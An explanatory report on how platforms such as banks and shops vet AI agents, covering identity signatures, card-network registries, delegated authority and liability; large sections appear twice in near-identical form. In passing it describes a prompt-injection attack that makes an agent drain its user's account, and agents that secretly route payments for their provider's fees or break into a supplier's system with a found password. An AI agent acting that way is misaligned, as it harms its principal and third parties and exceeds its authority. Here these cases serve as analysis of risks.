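# Should platforms judge the competence of AI agents or only verify who is behind them?

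## What a platform can ask of an agent at the door

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone else. For example, it can book a flight on an airline's site or pay a bill through a bank, where a chatbot would only explain how. Most of these services belong to neither the agent's user nor its maker, so their owners receive instructions from software they did not build and usually cannot inspect. This report calls any service in this position a platform, whether it is a bank, a stock exchange, a shop, an app store, or a company that takes requests from other firms' programs through an API (application programming interface). The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and the agent provider is the company or person that builds or runs it.

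Every platform has to decide on what terms to admit AI agents. It can verify only who is behind an agent, much as a bank verifies a new customer, and leave the quality of the agent's work to whoever chose it. Or it can examine the agent itself for skill and faithfulness, and reject those that fall short.

The choice became urgent for banks and shops in autumn 2026. In September Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can act in its users' accounts. *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said in one week of October that outside agents could not move customers' money. By late November Amazon had blocked purchases through Muse and United Airlines had said it would limit ticket purchases by AI, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability*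 (2026). *‘Know your agent’* (Gordon, 2026) cites a January estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that agents could steer as much as $5 trillion of consumer spending by 2030.

There is less public evidence of harm than this reaction might suggest. The news outlet Axios reported on 22 October, citing unnamed sources, that some agents inside bank accounts had attempted actions that seemed independent of their users' instructions. In Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), a person familiar with Morgan Stanley said that the bank had seen no rogue agents, and Schwab's chief executive, who gets a daily count of the agents his firm blocks, said "it's not many".

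### One invoice, six questions

For example, a bakery owner gives an agent access to the bakery's email and online bank account, with instructions to pay suppliers' invoices when they are due. The flour mill emails an invoice for $4,200, and the agent instructs the bank to pay it. The owner is the principal, the bank is the platform, and the mill is the counterparty, meaning the other side of the transaction. The bank receives an amount, an account number and a date, but not the email or the invoice.

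Before it pays, the bank could ask six things, roughly in this order:

1. Who is the principal?
2. Who is the agent provider?
3. Did the principal authorise this action?
4. Does the agent do such tasks reliably?
5. Does it pursue what the principal wants?
6. Has it behaved well before?

A bank can in principle establish an agent's principal, provider and authority when the instruction arrives, because all three can be documented. The finance industry has started with these questions. At a forum in Macau that Gordon covered, Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, asked, "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" Ant's payments arm is working with Visa and Mastercard on a shared know-your-agent scheme. To judge reliability, faithfulness and past behaviour, the bank needs evidence from elsewhere, such as tests, logs and the experience of other platforms, and that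 evidence supports only a forecast.

Answering one question tells a bank little about the next, so it may be certain who the principal is without knowing who provides the agent. This happens often because many customers give the agent their username and password, as an Axios reporter explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), and the agent then logs in as they would. At a conference in June, two industry leaders warned that banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, 2026).

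The provider's name also gives a platform only limited information about an agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes between the trained model, the agent that someone configures from it with instructions and tools, the copy running at a given moment, and the authority that a principal has delegated to that copy. A bank that recognises the model may still not know who wrote the agent's instructions.

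An agent from a well-known provider may still lack authority for what it does. The owner may have connected it only to read balances, but it sends a payment. Or the owner may have allowed payments to the mill, but it pays a firm the bakery has never dealt with. Banks mostly lack proof of delegated authority, which would show that the principal allowed this agent to take this kind of action. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, a gap that panelists discussed at a banking conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

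Now suppose the owner did authorise payments to the mill, in writing, up to $5,000 each, but the invoice is a forgery. Somebody has copied the mill's letterhead and changed the account number. The agent pays the thief, even though the principal is genuine, the provider is reputable and the authority is in order. This is a failure of competence, meaning how reliably an agent does the task its principal set, within the principal's limits. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do, since the same model may respond differently to the same input. Competence is therefore a rate, and a bank that tests for it has to decide what rate is good enough. An agent that catches 98 forgeries in 100 would meet some standards and fall far short of others.

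For some kinds of work, a platform can check the product instead of the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that someone who doubts a programming agent can run software to verify its code. The bank can't check the invoice payment this way, because a payment to the forger looks much like a payment to the mill. But people pay forged invoices too, and banks don't test their customers' bookkeeping before letting them send money. Anyone who wants the bank to test the agent has to explain why software should meet a standard that the bank never applied to the owner.

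An agent can be excellent at paying invoices and still be misaligned. An aligned agent pursues what its principal intends and respects limits that protect others, and an agent can fail at either. It might fail the owner by routing every payment through a service that earns the agent's provider a fee. Or it might pay the right amount but break into the mill's system, using a password it found in an old email, to check that an invoice is real.

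Attacks blur the line between competence and alignment. Chan and colleagues give the example of a malicious actor who uses prompt injection (planting instructions in text the agent will read) to make the agent drain its user's bank account. One can call this a failure of skill, because the agent did not spot the trick, or of alignment, because it ended up working for the attacker. Someone testing for one may well miss such attacks if they assume the other test covers them.

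An agent's past behaviour can conflict with the results of these other checks. It may pass every test of skill and faithfulness even though another bank cut it off last month for paying the same invoices twice. A clean record is also limited evidence, because the provider can replace the model overnight and keep the name. Chan and colleagues point out that even without a replacement, instances of the same agent, each with its own user, memory and tools, can behave differently and may deserve different treatment.

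Skill and loyalty also don't make up for a platform's mistake about who the agent's principal is. A thief with the owner's stolen password can use an agent too, and a more capable and faithful agent will empty the account sooner.

### Who bears the loss

Under the terms that some banks now write, the bakery bears the $4,200 loss from the forged invoice. Wells Fargo changed its terms on 24 November 2026 and announced the change in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the new wording, which treats whatever a customer's agent submits as "authorized directly by you, without further verification". The Korea Daily reported that, unless a consumer-protection statute provides otherwise, the customer pays even when the agent misreads an instruction or exceeds its limits, and the bank accepts no duty to check whether an instruction is valid or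 within the customer's permission. Wells Fargo therefore accepts an answer to the question about the principal in place of answers to the other five questions.

Banks disagree about who should pay when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Bill Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC, wants AI developers to bear responsibility. According to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), Citi has instead put responsibility on customers by revising its terms to treat an agent's transactions as ones they approved. It also cautions them against using outside agents on its platforms at all.

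Some losses fall on the counterparty. The real mill has delivered its flour but has not been paid. The bakery still owes it the money, so the payment may only be a few weeks late, but if the bakery cannot afford to pay twice, the mill loses the full amount. A shop can also lose money when it ships goods that an agent ordered by mistake and the customer disputes the charge. Neither the mill nor the shop chose the agent, and they may not know that one was involved.

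The platform pays for investigations, disputes and refunds that the law requires. Bank of America will keep its restrictions on AI agents until it has worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises, as Albu (2026) writes in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*.

But platforms can also lose money when agents work well. The average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, and an agent could move idle cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. According to figures that Albu takes from a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. An agent that moves the bakery's spare cash to a better account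 is competent and aligned, but the bank loses money. So a loss to the platform is not automatically a reason to keep an agent out, and one way to test a bank's safety argument is to ask whether it would also exclude this agent.

Finally, an agent can hurt the platform's other users. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a forged invoice that fools the bakery's agent may fool the same agent in thousands of other accounts, and fraudsters will learn which layout works. This is one answer to the point about bookkeeping exams, since a careless owner's mistakes aren't repeated across other owners' accounts. Chan and colleagues consider worms that spread from agent to agent through text or images, which a platform might stop by suspending the agents' access while people carry on as usual. The Apollo economist's worry about deposits also partly belongs here, because banks lend out of those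 cheap deposits and the change would affect borrowers.

This sorting matters because a platform has a stronger claim to judge an agent when other users or counterparties stand to lose than when only the principal does. Those other parties never agreed to the risk, and often only the platform is in a position to protect them. The bakery's owner, by contrast, chose the agent, benefits from it, and can dismiss it. If the owner would rather accept an occasional wrong payment than spend every Sunday on invoices, the bank is in a poor position to overrule that choice, particularly if its terms already make the owner bear the loss.

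Three replies narrow the owner's argument but, I think, do not defeat it. First, owners cannot easily tell a good agent from a bad one. Second, statutes may make the bank bear part of the loss regardless of its terms, and a bank that must refund a mistake has a stronger claim to prevent it. Third, mistakes that hurt *only* the principal are probably rarer than the argument suggests. Paying the forged invoice also funded a thief and left a mill unpaid.

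## What a platform can ask of an agent at the door

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone else, such as booking a flight on an airline's site or paying a bill through a bank, whereas a chatbot only explains how to do these things. Most of the sites an agent uses belong to neither its user nor its maker, so their owners receive instructions from software they did not build and usually cannot inspect. A platform is any service in this position, such as a bank, a stock exchange, a shop, an app store, or a company that takes requests from other firms' programs through an API (application programming interface). An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and the agent provider is the company or person that builds or runs it.

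Every platform must decide on what terms to admit AI agents. It can verify only who is behind an agent, as a bank verifies a new customer, and leave the quality of the agent's work to whoever chose it. Or it can test the agent itself for skill and faithfulness, and reject it if it falls short.

For banks and shops the choice became urgent in autumn 2026. In September Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can act in its users' accounts. In one week in October, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab said that outside agents could not move customers' money, the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). By late November Amazon had blocked purchases through Muse and United Airlines had said it would limit ticket purchases by AI, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). Gordon's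 *‘Know your agent’* (2026) cites a January estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that agents could steer as much as $5 trillion of consumer spending by 2030.

There is less public evidence of harm than this reaction might suggest. The news outlet Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on 22 October that some agents inside bank accounts had attempted actions that seemed independent of their users' instructions. In Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), a person familiar with Morgan Stanley said the bank had seen no rogue agents, and Schwab's chief executive, who gets a daily count of the agents his firm blocks, said "it's not many."

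### One invoice, six questions

Suppose a bakery's owner gives an agent access to the bakery's email and bank account and tells it to pay suppliers' invoices as they fall due. The flour mill emails an invoice for $4,200, and the agent instructs the bank to pay it. The owner is the principal, the bank is the platform, and the mill is the counterparty, meaning the other side of the transaction. The bank receives an amount, an account number and a date, but doesn't see the email or the invoice.

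Before it pays, the bank could ask six things, roughly in this order:

1. Who is the principal?
2. Who is the agent provider?
3. Did the principal authorise this action?
4. Does the agent do such tasks reliably?
5. Does it pursue what the principal wants?
6. Has it behaved well before?

A bank can in principle establish an agent's principal, provider and authority when the instruction arrives, because somebody can document them. The finance industry has started with these three. At a forum in Macau that Gordon covered, Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, asked, "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" Ant's payments arm is working with Visa and Mastercard on a shared know-your-agent scheme. The bank needs evidence from elsewhere, such as tests, logs and the experience of other platforms, to assess reliability, faithfulness and past behaviour, and that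 evidence can only support a forecast.

A good answer to one question tells the bank little about the next, so a bank may be certain who the principal is without knowing who provides the agent. This happens often because many customers give the agent their username and password, as an Axios reporter explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026). The agent then logs in as the customer would. At a conference covered in Pape's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026), two industry leaders warned that banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

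The provider's name also identifies only part of what a platform is dealing with. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the agent someone builds from it by adding instructions and tools, the particular copy that is running, and the authority a principal has delegated to that copy. A bank that recognises the model may still not know who wrote the agent's instructions.

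An agent from a well-known provider may still lack authority for what it does. The owner may have connected it only to read balances, but it sends a payment, or the owner may have allowed payments to the mill, but it pays a firm the bakery has never dealt with. Banks often cannot see delegated authority, which is proof that the principal allowed this agent to take this kind of action. For example, a bank may know what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panelists at a banking conference discussed this gap in November.

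Now suppose that the owner did authorise payments to the mill, in writing, up to $5,000 each, but that somebody forged the invoice by copying the mill's letterhead and changing the account number. The agent pays the thief, even though the principal is genuine, the provider is reputable and the authority is in order. This is a failure of competence, meaning how reliably an agent does the task its principal set, within the limits its principal set. Otsuka and colleagues write that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do, since the same model may respond differently to the same input. Competence is therefore a rate, and a bank that tests for it has to decide what rate is acceptable. An agent that catches 98 forgeries in 100 would meet some standards and fall far short of others.

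For some kinds of work, a platform can check the product instead of the agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, note that someone who doubts a programming agent can run software to verify its code. The bank can't check the invoice payment this way, because to the bank a payment to the forger looks much like a payment to the mill. But people pay forged invoices too, and no bank tests its customers' bookkeeping before it lets them send money. Anyone who wants the bank to test the agent has to explain why software should meet a standard that the bank never applied to the owner.

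An agent can be excellent at paying invoices and still not serve the owner. Alignment means pursuing what the principal intends and respecting limits that protect others, and an agent can fail at either. It might route every payment through a service that earns the agent's provider a fee. Or it might check that an invoice is real by logging in to the mill's own system with a password it found in an old email. The owner's payment would then be correct, but the agent would have broken into the mill's system to make it.

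Attacks make competence and alignment hard to separate. Chan and colleagues give the example of a malicious actor who uses prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the agent will read) to make the agent drain its user's bank account. This can be called a failure of competence, because the agent did not spot the trick, or of alignment, because it ended up working for the attacker. If one tester checks competence and another checks alignment, each could easily leave such attacks to the other.

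An agent's past behaviour may differ from what these checks show. It may pass every test of skill and faithfulness even though another bank cut it off last month for paying the same invoices twice. A clean record can also mislead, because the provider can replace the model overnight and keep the name. Even if the model stays the same, as Chan and colleagues point out, different instances of the same agent can have different users and behave differently, so they may deserve different treatment.

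An agent's skill and loyalty don't make up for a platform's mistake about whom the agent acts for. A thief who has stolen an account owner's password can also use an agent, and an agent that is more capable and more loyal to the thief will empty the account faster.

### Who bears the loss

Under some banks' new terms, the bakery bears the $4,200 loss from the forged invoice. Wells Fargo changed its terms on 24 November 2026, according to its customer notice, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*. It now treats whatever a customer's agent submits as "authorized directly by you, without further verification" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). The Korea Daily reported that, unless a consumer-protection statute provides otherwise, the customer pays even when the agent misreads an instruction or exceeds its limits, and that the bank accepts no duty to check whether an instruction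 is valid or within the customer's permission. Of the six questions, Wells Fargo uses the answer to the one about the principal in place of answers to the other five.

The Korea Daily also reported that Citi similarly now treats an agent's transactions as approved by the customer. Citi also cautions customers against using outside agents on its platforms at all, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). Bill Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC, instead wants AI developers to bear responsibility for transactions that go wrong.

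Some losses fall on the counterparty. The real mill has delivered its flour but has not been paid. The bakery still owes it the money, so the payment may only be a few weeks late, but if the bakery cannot afford to pay twice, the mill may lose the whole sum. A shop that ships goods an agent ordered by mistake is in a similar position when the customer disputes the charge. Neither the mill nor the shop chose the agent, and they may not know that one was involved.

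The platform pays for investigations, disputes and legally required refunds. Bank of America will keep its restrictions on AI agents while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026).

But platforms can also lose money when agents work well. The average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, and an agent could move idle cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings, according to figures in Albu's account of a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm. An agent that moves the bakery's spare cash to a better account is competent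 and aligned, yet the bank loses money. So a loss to the platform is not automatically a reason to keep an agent out, and it is worth asking whether a bank's safety argument would also exclude this agent.

An agent can also hurt the platform's other users. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a forged invoice that fools the bakery's agent may fool the same agent in thousands of other accounts, and fraudsters will learn which layout works. A careless owner's mistakes aren't repeated across accounts in this way, which is some reason to hold software to a stricter standard than people. Chan and colleagues consider worms that spread among language models through text or images. A platform might contain such a worm by suspending agents' access while its human customers keep using the platform. The Apollo economist's worry about deposits is also partly about harm to other customers, since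 banks fund their lending from those cheap deposits and the change could affect borrowers.

This sorting matters because a platform's claim to judge an agent depends on who stands to lose. The claim is strong when other users or counterparties could be harmed, since they never agreed to the risk and the platform is often the only party able to protect them. It is weaker when only the principal loses. The bakery's owner chose the agent, benefits from it, and can dismiss it. If the owner would rather accept an occasional wrong payment than spend every Sunday on invoices, the bank is in a poor position to overrule that choice, especially if its terms already make the owner cover the loss.

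Three objections limit the owner's argument but don't defeat it. Owners cannot easily tell a good agent from a bad one. Statutes may make the bank bear part of the loss regardless of its terms, and a bank that must refund a mistake has more right to try to prevent it. Mistakes that hurt only the principal are probably rarer than the argument implies. The forged invoice, for example, also sent money to a thief and left a mill unpaid.

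### The main positions

Refusing every outside agent, as the large US banks mostly did in October, postpones the choice. JPMorgan will keep agents out until its own protective tools are ready, Albu reports, and Citi still lets customers give certain outside services read-only access to their account information. Refusal also raises the question of whether a platform may turn away an agent that its customer has chosen. Amazon has already sued the AI company Perplexity over this question. Platforms that admit outside agents have four main options, and a recurring comparison with road traffic in the paper by Chan and colleagues helps distinguish them.

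Supporters of identity checks alone want the platform to establish only the agent's principal, provider and authority. Licence plates similarly let the police and the courts find a driver, though they don't make anyone drive well. If whoever is liable for an agent can be found, they have a reason to choose or build a better one.

The forged invoice passes every identity check, which is an argument for admission tests. The platform would make each agent pass a test of competence or alignment before accepting its actions, as governments make people pass a driving test. This would catch some bad agents before they cost anyone money.

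Others would limit each action, whichever agent takes it, instead of examining the agent. The limits could include a spending cap, a hold on payments to a new account, or a requirement that a person approve a payment before money leaves. Bank of America favours human approval. Ant International already offers businesses an account from which agents can move money under set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026).

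A last group would have outside certifiers judge agents. A certifier tests agents against a published standard and issues a statement that any platform can read. Banks then don't have to pay for their own tests, and providers don't have to put their agents through hundreds of them, but the banks have to trust the certifier.

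## How platforms verify who is behind an agent

Before a platform can check who is behind an agent, it has to distinguish the agent's requests from other traffic, and fraud systems are bad at this. In *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, Daly (2026) quotes Lev Brodsky, technology chief of the payments company FinteqHub, on a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server with no sign of a person at the keyboard. A fraud system may well flag this as an attack, but an agent making a routine purchase for its owner looks the same.

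The older ways for software to identify itself do little to show who is behind an agent. A program usually sends a line of text with its name, called the User-Agent, but any other program can send the same line. A site can check the IP address, but many agents run on rented servers, so the address may reveal little more than the name of the cloud company. A provider could agree on a secret password with a site, but it would have to do so with every site its agents might visit.

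To address these problems, Meunier and Major (2026) propose using cryptographic signatures instead in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Their scheme, called Web Bot Auth, is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. The two authors work at Google and at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites and began using these signatures to verify bots in July 2025.

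### One signed request

Suppose the bakery's owner asks the agent to order a dough mixer from an online shop. The agent's provider has already generated a pair of matching keys. The private key makes signatures, and the provider keeps it secret. The public key can check those signatures but cannot make them, so the provider publishes it in a file at a standard address on its own website and never has to contact the shop.

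When the agent is ready to order, it assembles a short text called the signature base from the parts of the request that it is going to sign. For the mixer the text might look like this, with the last line wrapped and the key's identifier shortened:

```
"@authority": shop.example
"@path": /orders
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agents.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
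  ;created=1796461200;expires=1796461500
  ;keyid="k7Qx...";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The first two lines give the shop's domain and the page that receives the order. The third gives the provider's website, where the shop can find the public key. The last line lists the signed parts, the signature's start and expiry times (in seconds since 1970, here five minutes apart), an identifier for the key, and a tag that marks the request as using Web Bot Auth. An agent may leave out the page, but the draft requires the rest in some form.

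The agent signs the signature base with the private key. It then sends the order with three extra headers, which are lines of information sent with a web request. They contain the signature, the details from the last line of the signature base, and the address of the provider's website. The agent doesn't send the signature base because the shop can rebuild it from the request.

If the shop uses Cloudflare, Cloudflare does the checking before the request reaches the shop. Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) gives the order of the checks:

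1. Are all three headers present?
2. Does the identifier belong to a key that Cloudflare already knows?
3. Has the signature expired?
4. Is the tag correct?
5. Does the signature match? Cloudflare rebuilds the signature base from the request it received and tests the signature against it with the public key.

If somebody changes the page or domain in transit, the rebuilt text won't match the text the agent signed, and the last check fails. The shop also has to look up the key together with the address that published it. Otherwise an impostor could sign with its own valid key and put a well-known provider's address in the header.

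A check can also be inconclusive, for instance because the provider's website is down. Meunier and Major advise platforms to treat such a request as unverified rather than forged. When a check fails, Cloudflare goes back to its older methods of identifying bots. If a request has no signature, the shop can't tell whether it came from a person, an honest agent that doesn't use the scheme, or a thief. Under the draft, the shop can decide whether to refuse the request and ask for a signature.

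### What Visa adds

With Web Bot Auth alone, the shop can tell that today's request comes from the same provider as yesterday's. But anyone with a website can publish a key, so a shop that meets a provider for the first time has no reason to trust it. To address this, Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Visa approves agents and publishes their public keys in its own directory, and the shop accepts signatures that match a key listed there. Mastercard runs a similar directory for its Agent Pay scheme (Lohe and Allen, *Securing agentic commerce*, Cloudflare blog).

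Both card networks also changed the signature's tag to show whether the agent is there to browse or to pay, so a shop can let an agent compare prices and still refuse its orders. They also require each signature to contain a nonce, a value that the agent uses only once. Cloudflare stores recent nonces and rejects any request that repeats one, which stops people from copying a genuine request and sending it again. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, a Visa-approved agent can also tell the shop whether the customer already has an account there and pass on payment details.

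A place in the registry is worth something to a shop only if Visa has looked into the companies it lists. Visa's *Getting Started* guide to Visa Intelligent Commerce, the programme through which agents pay with Visa cards, sets out what a company has to supply. A provider with a single branded agent can connect directly. Smaller providers can go through an "agent enabler", a company that connects to Visa for many of them at once. When an enabler registers a provider, the form requires:

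- the provider's legal name, public website, city and country
- an email address for official communications
- a tax or employer number, or else the details of the bank that handles its card payments
- technical settings, including the security method for its connection

A company that connects directly to Visa also needs a business identifier from Visa, a public key for encrypting customers' instructions, and a certificate that identifies its computers to Visa's. It must also enter its agent in the registry so that Visa can check the agent's signature whenever the agent requests payment details. These requirements provide good evidence of which company is responsible, but they don't assess how well the agent shops.

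The company then works through three stages and needs Visa's approval to move from one to the next. It first builds its integration in a sandbox, a practice system with made-up data, where just getting connected takes about ten business days. It then does the same in a certification system, also with test data. Only certified companies reach production, where the agent spends real money. TechInformed's *Visa opens one integration for AI agent payments* reports that in December 2025 more than 30 partners were building in the sandbox and more than 20 agents and enablers were integrating directly.

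The guide describes certification only as validating that the integration meets Visa's requirements. It mentions no test of whether the agent buys the right product, notices a bad price or resists a fraudulent shop. Certification is therefore a conformance test, which checks that software follows a platform's protocol correctly. An agent that orders twelve mixers when the owner wanted one could pass if it formats the orders correctly. Certification for Click to Pay, another Visa product, is of the same kind. Visa requires companies to complete test cases for each API and pass compliance checks on the business.

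Visa may examine more than its guide describes. Its head of growth, Rubail Birwadker, told VentureBeat in 2025 that approved agents meet Visa's "standards for trust and reliability". But he did not give the criteria, and Visa declined to say how many agents it had approved or how long vetting took. A shop can't rely on a standard it hasn't seen, so for now it should treat Visa's approval as evidence about the company and its software connection. A separate programme, Agentic Ready, uses live cards and real merchants, but PYMNTS's *Visa Expands Agentic Ready Program to LatAm and Asia* describes it as a way for banks and payment partners to try out agents' payments, not as an exam for the agents.

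### Cloudflare's additional test of conduct

Cloudflare requires less paperwork than Visa but looks more closely at behaviour. Its *Verified bots* policy requires a bot or agent to identify itself honestly and to behave non-abusively. A Web Bot Auth signature is enough to meet the first requirement, though Cloudflare still accepts some older methods. To meet the second, the bot must keep its request rate reasonable and obey robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner states what automated visitors may do. Cloudflare must also not have observed the bot attacking sites or evading their owners' preferences.

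A bot can later lose its status. Cloudflare's examples of breaches include unpatched security holes, an attacker taking over the bot's IP addresses, and traffic that doesn't fit the operator's declared purpose. The status therefore partly shows whether an agent has behaved well before. Because Cloudflare handles traffic for so many websites, it can notice conduct that no single shop would see.

But the policy concerns conduct towards websites. An agent that visits politely and at a modest rate, then buys its principal the wrong mixer, does not breach it. Cloudflare's second bar therefore covers one part of alignment, respect for limits that protect others, but gives little evidence of the agent's competence or its loyalty to its principal. Visa's application would identify the company behind a badly behaved agent more firmly than Cloudflare's two bars do, since a company can sign its requests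 honestly without disclosing a tax number.

### Proof that the principal agreed

Neither a signature nor a registry entry shows that the bakery's owner wanted a mixer. Meunier and Major leave delegation out of Web Bot Auth and expect a separate standard to cover it.

Visa records the customer's instruction and compares the payment with it twice. To buy the mixer this way, the owner first enrols a card with the agent. The bank that issued the card verifies the owner's identity, and the agent receives a token, a substitute card number that only it can use. The owner also creates a passkey, a login credential tied to their phone or computer.

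Say the agent then finds a mixer for $380. The owner approves the purchase with the passkey, which gives Visa an instruction it can trace to the owner's device. Next the agent asks Visa for payment details specific to this shop and this amount. Visa compares the agent's request with the owner's instruction, and this check should stop an agent that tries to spend $3,800. If the two agree, the agent receives the details and enters them at the shop's checkout. When the shop requests payment, Visa compares the charge with the agent's request, which should catch a shop that adds $50 to the bill.

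The scheme depends on Visa knowing that both records refer to the same shop. The agent and the shop's bank may identify the shop differently, and Visa lists a mechanism for linking the two identifiers among the supporting services that still have to be in place.

This is much better evidence than a customer's password, and it would also stop some forged invoices. If the owner approves $4,200 for the flour mill and the agent then requests payment details for another business, the request doesn't match the approval. But if the agent copies the payee from the forged invoice and the owner approves it without noticing, every later check succeeds, because each one compares the payment with an instruction that was already wrong.

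Approving each purchase also uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save. An owner who wants invoices paid overnight needs to give a standing instruction, such as a monthly budget, which is harder to check. If the agent spends the budget at five shops, none of them can see how much is left. EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind the EMV card standards, published a draft framework on 1 September to deal with this. It proposes a shared record of what the customer has authorised, including recurring purchases and cumulative budgets, which the parties to a payment could consult and update before, during and after a purchase. EMVCo took comments until the end of September and has yet to turn the framework into specifications.

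### Know-your-agent schemes

A provider may now have to prove who it is to each payment network separately. On 10 September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced a shared know-your-agent scheme that would let the three companies recognise one another's trust signals. The scheme is named after "know your customer", the identity checks that banks run on new clients. Each network would keep its own verification process and make its own decisions, so Visa could still reject an agent that Mastercard had accepted.

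Ant International (2026) and its partners announced three measures. The first would link every agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation. The second would set shared certification requirements covering an agent's security and also its behaviour, "to ensure it operates as expected". The third would continuously monitor agents' transactions and feed the results back into their certification.

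Behavioural requirements would take the card networks well beyond checking identity, and beyond the certification stage in Visa's current guide. But the announcement lists no such requirements and gives no pass mark, and the companies say they are exploring ways to work towards common principles. Ant seems the keenest to go further. Its chief innovation officer, Jiang-Ming Yang, looks forward to using data on agents' capabilities and performance, and Ant's payment protocol already includes an Agent Trust Rating that controls how much autonomy an agent gets, according to FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol*.

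Benson Wong, head of digital at JPMorgan Private Bank, told Fortune that he had never seen an agent's technology lead to an undesirable outcome. Fortune reports that the difficulties he saw were in the operating model, compliance and controls around the agent. If his experience is typical, a behavioural exam would address the smaller problem. But this is one person's experience at one bank, and banks have so far given outside agents little opportunity to fail.

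Two pilots that Daly reported in November show how know-your-agent checks work in practice. In the first, agents make approved invoice payments between two business platforms, BILL on the buyer's side and Billtrust on the supplier's. When an agent starts a payment, Billtrust authenticates the agent using Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, and BILL then completes the payment. This is close to the bakery's case, except that these payments have been approved, so whoever approves them still has to catch the forgeries.

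The second pilot has a more detailed check on authority. Kinexys, the blockchain unit of JPMorgan's payments business, let an agent from the South Korean card company Hyundai Card manage a euro account in Frankfurt. The agent could request currency trades when the account ran short. Hyundai Card had already defined the agent's permissions in a digitally signed mandate. For each request, Kinexys verified the agent's identity and authority and compared the trade with the mandate. An agent on the Kinexys side could then execute the trade, pass it to a person for review, or refuse it.

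JPMorgan was thus testing a client's agent in the same autumn that it barred outside agents from its customers' accounts. The two policies are consistent because, in the pilot, the bank dealt with one agent from a corporate client it knew, doing one kind of task under written limits. A retail bank may face thousands of different agents that log in with customers' passwords and have no mandate the bank can read. Kinexys plans to try arrangements with more than two agents next. Brodsky expects agents to be mostly confined to payments a person has approved beforehand until know-your-agent checks are part of ordinary payment and fraud systems.

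### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody who held a key published at the provider's address signed certain parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. It also doesn't show which model is running, which would take attestation, a separate kind of technical evidence. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* goes further, claiming that the check ensures a request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. However, the check can detect changes only to the parts that the agent signed, and the source's trustworthiness depends on Visa's vetting, since a dishonest company's signature would pass the same mathematical test.

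In the mixer example, the agent signed the shop's domain and the page but not the body of the request, which contains the quantity and delivery address. A dishonest company that handles the traffic between agent and shop could therefore change one mixer to twelve, and the signature would still be valid. The agent can protect the body by signing a digest, a short fingerprint of its contents. The draft doesn't require this because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body. If the agent signs only the domain, anyone who captures the signature can reuse it for any page on the site until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Visa's nonce prevents a signature from being used twice but would not reveal a change to the body of the first request.

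Anyone who steals a provider's private key can sign requests that look exactly like the provider's own. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key, so the provider can only delete the public key from its website and wait for platforms to refresh their saved copies. The sample key file in the draft allows platforms to keep a copy for a day, so the thief might still be able to sign in the provider's name for up to a day after the key is deleted. Signatures also don't stop thieves from using the stolen passwords discussed earlier, because a reputable provider's agent will sign a thief's requests like any other customer's.

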